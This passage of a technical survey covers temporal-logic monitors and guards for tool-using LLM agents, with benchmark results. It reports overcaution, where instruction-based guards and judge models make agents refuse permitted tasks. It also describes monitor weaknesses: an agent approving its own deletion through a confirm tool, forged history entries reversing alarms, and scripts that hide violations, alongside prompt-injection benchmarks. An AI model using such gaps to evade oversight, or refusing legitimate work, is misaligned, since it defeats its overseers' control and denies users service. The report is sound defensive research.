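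Agent-C therefore guarantees that a compliant history stays compliant. This follows by induction, because the empty history complies and Agent-C adds a call only if the longer history also complies. The guard for N1 with a lookahead of one works in the same way. The agent may not finish its task, however, because Agent-C stops after a set number of failed attempts.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write each rule as a contract made up of an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption is what the agent may rely on, such as a service that reports approvals correctly. The guarantee is what the agent must do under that assumption. Both are formulas of LTL on finite traces, with future operators. Their system, ContrAgent, also checks each call before it runs. When it rejects a call, it can identify the missing step to the model, such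 as a policy check before a refund.

They prove that for safety guarantees, on runs where the assumption holds, checking the finished record finds a violation if and only if checking during the run would have found one. However, their program rewrites each formula step by step, much like Cranefield's monitor, and can detect a violation later than the first bad prefix. It may therefore allow a call after which the agent cannot comply.

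*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a first-order version of LTL whose variables range over values in the trace, such as file names. During a run, it can block a call if the history including that call definitely breaks a rule. It checks rules such as "cite every search eventually" when the run ends. In block-and-warn mode, a blocked call goes through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments, so this mode does not guarantee compliance.

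A check can also run before the agent makes any calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL, a design in which a model first writes its whole plan as a short program. A model checker examines every path through the plan, and if it finds a violation, the model must repair the plan. The formulas are in CTL, but ordering rules use atoms that stay true after an event has occurred, which are the stored bits for the past-time operator "once". CaMeLoT can reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. The other six depend on facts available only when the plan runs.

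When several agents share a workflow, each may know only part of the history. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) therefore uses past-time guards that refer only to events visible to the agent making the choice.

### The cost of blocking

A guard that blocks calls can prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. Xiao and colleagues measured this on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains such as banking and healthcare. Each task has a written procedure that permits or forbids the customer's request. The table shows averages for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

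| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Putting the procedure in the instructions and using the second model both made the agent refuse too often. The problem grew with the length of the procedure. With ten or more constraints, the agent that had the procedure in its instructions completed only 18% of permitted tasks. ContrAgent reduced the completion rate only slightly overall, but in healthcare the rate fell from 90% to 83%. Xiao and colleagues explain that the agent was told the call was blocked and could have tried again, but did not.

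Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in retail and air travel. With Agent-C, compliance with the policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility, the share of tasks completed while complying, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Because utility excludes tasks that an unguarded agent completes by breaking a rule, these results do not show whether blocking reduces the total number of tasks completed.

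How a guard responds to a violation matters too. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on synthetic procedures that needed 2 to 50 tool calls. Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. A stricter mode, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, was the worst setting for four models because the agents had no chance to recover.

### Scores and rewards

AgentLTL can also grade a finished run. Each rule $\kappa_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the score is the weighted share of rules that the run satisfies:

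$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the violated rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

A score is useful for training because it gives the agent partial credit, but it can hide a serious breach. If an agent pays without approval and satisfies nine other rules of equal weight, it scores 0.9.

Elkoussy and Perez used the compliance score as half of the reward for fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 examples. The other half came from correct answers and similarity to a reference solution. On procedural patterns left out of the training data, the model's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5, though the gains may not be due to the temporal rules alone. Like the restraining bolts described earlier, this training can change how an agent behaves, but it does not rule out future violations.

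### Replaying recorded runs

Past-time rules are useful only if the record contains the events they refer to. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for the first-order logic of Basin and colleagues. They wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying something, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out, or operating a device.

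The runs came from three public benchmarks. AgentDojo contains ordinary office tasks and attempts to hijack the agent, STAC contains only attacks, and R-Judge contains records labelled safe or unsafe.

| Runs | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% (347 of 483) | – |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| R-Judge | 23.6% (71 of 301) | 16.3% (44 of 270) |

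The AgentDojo detection rate covers only successful attacks. MonPoly flagged 52.4% of these runs before the last harmful call, which would have left time to prevent it.

These results provide little evidence about temporal logic, because the runs almost never included approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains one, so $\mathsf{P}\,\textit{approve}$ is always false and the rule reduces to "take no risky action". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. They also consider the false-alarm rate of 29.3% too high for a guard, though perhaps acceptable for choosing runs for a person to review.

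History did help when the record contained it. In the banking tasks, they replaced "flag every transfer" with "flag every transfer to a payee who has not appeared in earlier account data":

$$\textit{transfer}(p) \wedge \neg\mathsf{P}\,\textit{known}(p)$$

The new rule cut false alarms on GPT-4o's harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, while detection fell less, from 79.2% to 70%. There were only 25 of these harmless runs, but the pattern held across 700 runs by various models, where the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

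This rule depends on a trustworthy history. False entries could make an unknown payee appear known, and in tests they reversed 94% of the correct alarms. Kekatos and colleagues then redefined *known* to count only payees returned by a lookup that the agent itself had made. This stopped all the tested cases without changing detection or false alarms on ordinary runs.

Better logging alone would not supply the missing approvals, because an AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve a proposed action. In τ-bench, where users and agents converse, 52.5% of runs contain an explicit permission before the agent changes any data. But τ-bench does not label attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many a monitor would detect. The three attack and safety benchmarks also lack real timestamps, so they can't be used to test rules such as "within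 24 hours of consent". Kekatos and colleagues propose that every logged event include twelve fields, among them a timestamp, an approval number and the state before and after.

ContrAgent did much better on two of the same benchmarks. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of attacks from 18% to 5.3% across 22 models, with 0.8% false alarms. On R-Judge, it found 87% of unsafe records, compared with 23.6% for the five general rules. But its rules relied much more on information from the benchmarks. The AgentDojo rules used the benchmark's information about the legitimate targets of each task, and the R-Judge rules came from the benchmark's list of risks. A company that deploys an agent has to write down such information itself.

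### From a written rule to a formula

Kamath and colleagues report that the most capable language models can translate ordinary language into Agent-C's rules. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando agrees that language models are good at such translation but warns that they are still error-prone and offer no formal guarantees.

The newer systems therefore restrict what the model may write. In CaMeLoT, the model only fills in templates such as "$b$ is allowed only after $a$", and ordinary code rejects unknown tools and produces the formula. In ContrAgent, the model writes a formula with placeholders, and a program replaces them with predicates from a fixed list. The system then translates the result back into English for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues used reviewed rules in their experiments and left the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

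These precautions prevent malformed formulas, but a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. Xiao and colleagues give one example in which, after reading untrusted content, an agent must reconfirm before it sends anything. They write this rule with "weak until" as $\neg\textit{send} \mathbin{\mathsf{W}} \textit{reconfirm}$. The comparison below is this report's own, and bold type marks the wrong verdicts.

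| History | Rule in English | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| read, send | forbidden | forbidden |
| read, reconfirm, send | allowed | allowed |
| send, with nothing read | allowed | **forbidden** |
| reconfirm, read, send | forbidden | **allowed** |

The formula has no term for reading, and one confirmation at the start permits every later message. The past-time violation formula $\textit{send} \wedge (\neg\textit{reconfirm} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{read})$ classifies all four histories correctly.

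Agent-C's printed rules have similar gaps. The shop's policy lets the agent identify customers by email or by name and postcode, but the printed rule accepts only email, so it would block some legitimate requests. The policy also allows refunds to an existing gift card. The printed condition accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so something else must check that the customer has such a card.

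CaMeLoT expresses the rule "confirm the host before isolating it" with the ordinary "until" operator, which requires a confirmation on every path. This is too strict, because a plan that dismisses a false alert without isolating anything would break the rule unless it also confirmed the host.

Rules can also be missing. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models, their contracts caught 75.1% of the unsafe runs. Correcting the most important atom raised this only to 75.4%, so the researchers attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the rules. The contracts caught only 54.7% of the unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 98% in the live test with the same model does not measure how complete the rules are.

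### From events to propositions

Before a monitor can evaluate $\textit{approve}(x)$, another program has to decide which events count as approvals. Kekatos and colleagues did this by searching for keywords in tool names. They checked the method on 54 tool names they had classified by hand, and it was exactly right for 47.

The keyword lists can easily misclassify tool calls. "Grant" is on the list for approvals, so a call to a tool named *grant_access* would count as an approval of later actions in the same run. "Revoke" is on the list of destructive actions, so withdrawing an approval would need approval. The general rules also ignore the arguments of each call. In the STAC test, the variable in the formula stands for the run, not the object, so an approval to delete one file would also cover deleting any other file in that run.

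One STAC run shows a more serious problem, which is that an agent can supply its own approval. The agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named *confirm_for_deletion* and then deletes something. The monitor counts the third call as an approval and raises no alarm, although every run in STAC is an attack. The approval atom should be true only if a person entitled to approve has done so, which requires the log to record who acted.

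CaMeLoT's security example has a related weakness. The rule "human approval before strong action" uses an atom that becomes true when the agent has *requested* approval. The rule is enforced only if the request tool waits for an answer and stops the plan when a human refuses.

The mapping is even harder for free text. Suppose a monitor checks a bank's assistant against the rule $\textit{disclose} \rightarrow \mathsf{P}\,\textit{verified}$, using only the messages of the conversation. The formula is simple, but its verdict depends on correctly identifying which messages disclose something and which verify the customer. If a customer writes "I would approve this if it were cheaper", a mapping that looks for the word "approve" will wrongly record an approval.

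Some actions produce no event that the monitor could classify. An agent with a command-line tool can delete a file by running a script, and the log shows only that the script ran. In an example from *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a script creates a forbidden directory and a later step removes it, so neither the log nor the final state of the computer shows the violation.

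Their framework, RAS-Eval, therefore observes the computer during the run as well as the tool calls. Its formulas can test, for instance, whether a certain file exists now. To limit overhead, RAS-Eval records only the facts that appear in the formulas. Its language has both past and future operators, and a model checker evaluates the formulas on the recorded run. RAS-Eval tests agents before deployment, so it does not block anything.

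An agent can also cause harm through the text it writes. About 29% of the STAC cases involve harmful text or misplaced trust in a tool's result, which Kekatos and colleagues consider outside the reach of their method. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read such text directly and apply a norm without a formula. He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) tested this in a pilot study, *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*. They generated 80 short stories about a family at home and asked three models whether each story violated any of ten norms, such as "kids should not enter crawl spaces". They took the majority view of three human readers as the correct answer.

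GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 86% of cases, Mixtral in 81% and Llama 2 in 58%. The models averaged 82% on prohibitions and 68% on obligations. But GPT-4 missed 51% of the violations the humans found, and raised a false alarm in only 4% of the other cases. These rates imply that about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have agreed with the humans in about 79% of cases, close to GPT-4 and far above Llama 2.

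Those models are now obsolete, but later studies still find problems with language models as judges. On SOPBench, the language-model judge, which checked each call, blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent but let the agent complete only 24% of the permitted ones. DynaGuard, which also uses a language model as a guard, averaged 73.8% compliance with open-weight agents in Kamath and colleagues' tests, compared with 100% for Agent-C. Fu and colleagues add that such judges can hallucinate and can change their verdict when the evidence is merely reworded or reformatted.

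The comparison is closer when the harm depends on meaning. On R-Judge, ContrAgent scored 91.8% on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe records found. GPT-4o scored 74.4% and humans about 89%. Xiao and colleagues report that AgentAuditor, which uses a Gemini model with a memory of earlier cases, did better than ContrAgent. One judge's poor score therefore does not show that judges in general are weak, and a formula over tool calls cannot replace a judge when the rule is about the content of a message.

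### The record and the agent's conduct

A compliant record under enforcement does not show that an agent tends to obey the rules. Agent-C replaces a forbidden call before it runs, and ContrAgent removes rejected calls from the history it monitors. An agent that repeatedly tried to break a rule could therefore leave the same history of executed calls as one that never tried. To study how the agent itself behaves, an auditor needs either a separate log of rejected attempts or data from runs without enforcement.

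Xiao and colleagues' test with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, separates the agent's own compliance from the effect of the guard. When the procedure was only in the instructions, 45% of forbidden tasks ended safely, compared with 94% for the stronger model. With ContrAgent as the guard, the share stayed at 98%. That 98% measures the agent and the guard together, so it doesn't justify running the same agent without the guard.

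A recorded violation can also mislead. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the share of tasks that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts ranged from 25% to 60% across three domains. When each attempt also had to satisfy every procedural rule, the share was 0% in all three. Nearly all the successful runs broke the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the shares were 59%, 26% and 19%. The 0% is correct for the formulas taken together, but checking whether the agent gave unauthorised refunds requires looking at the violations of each rule separately.
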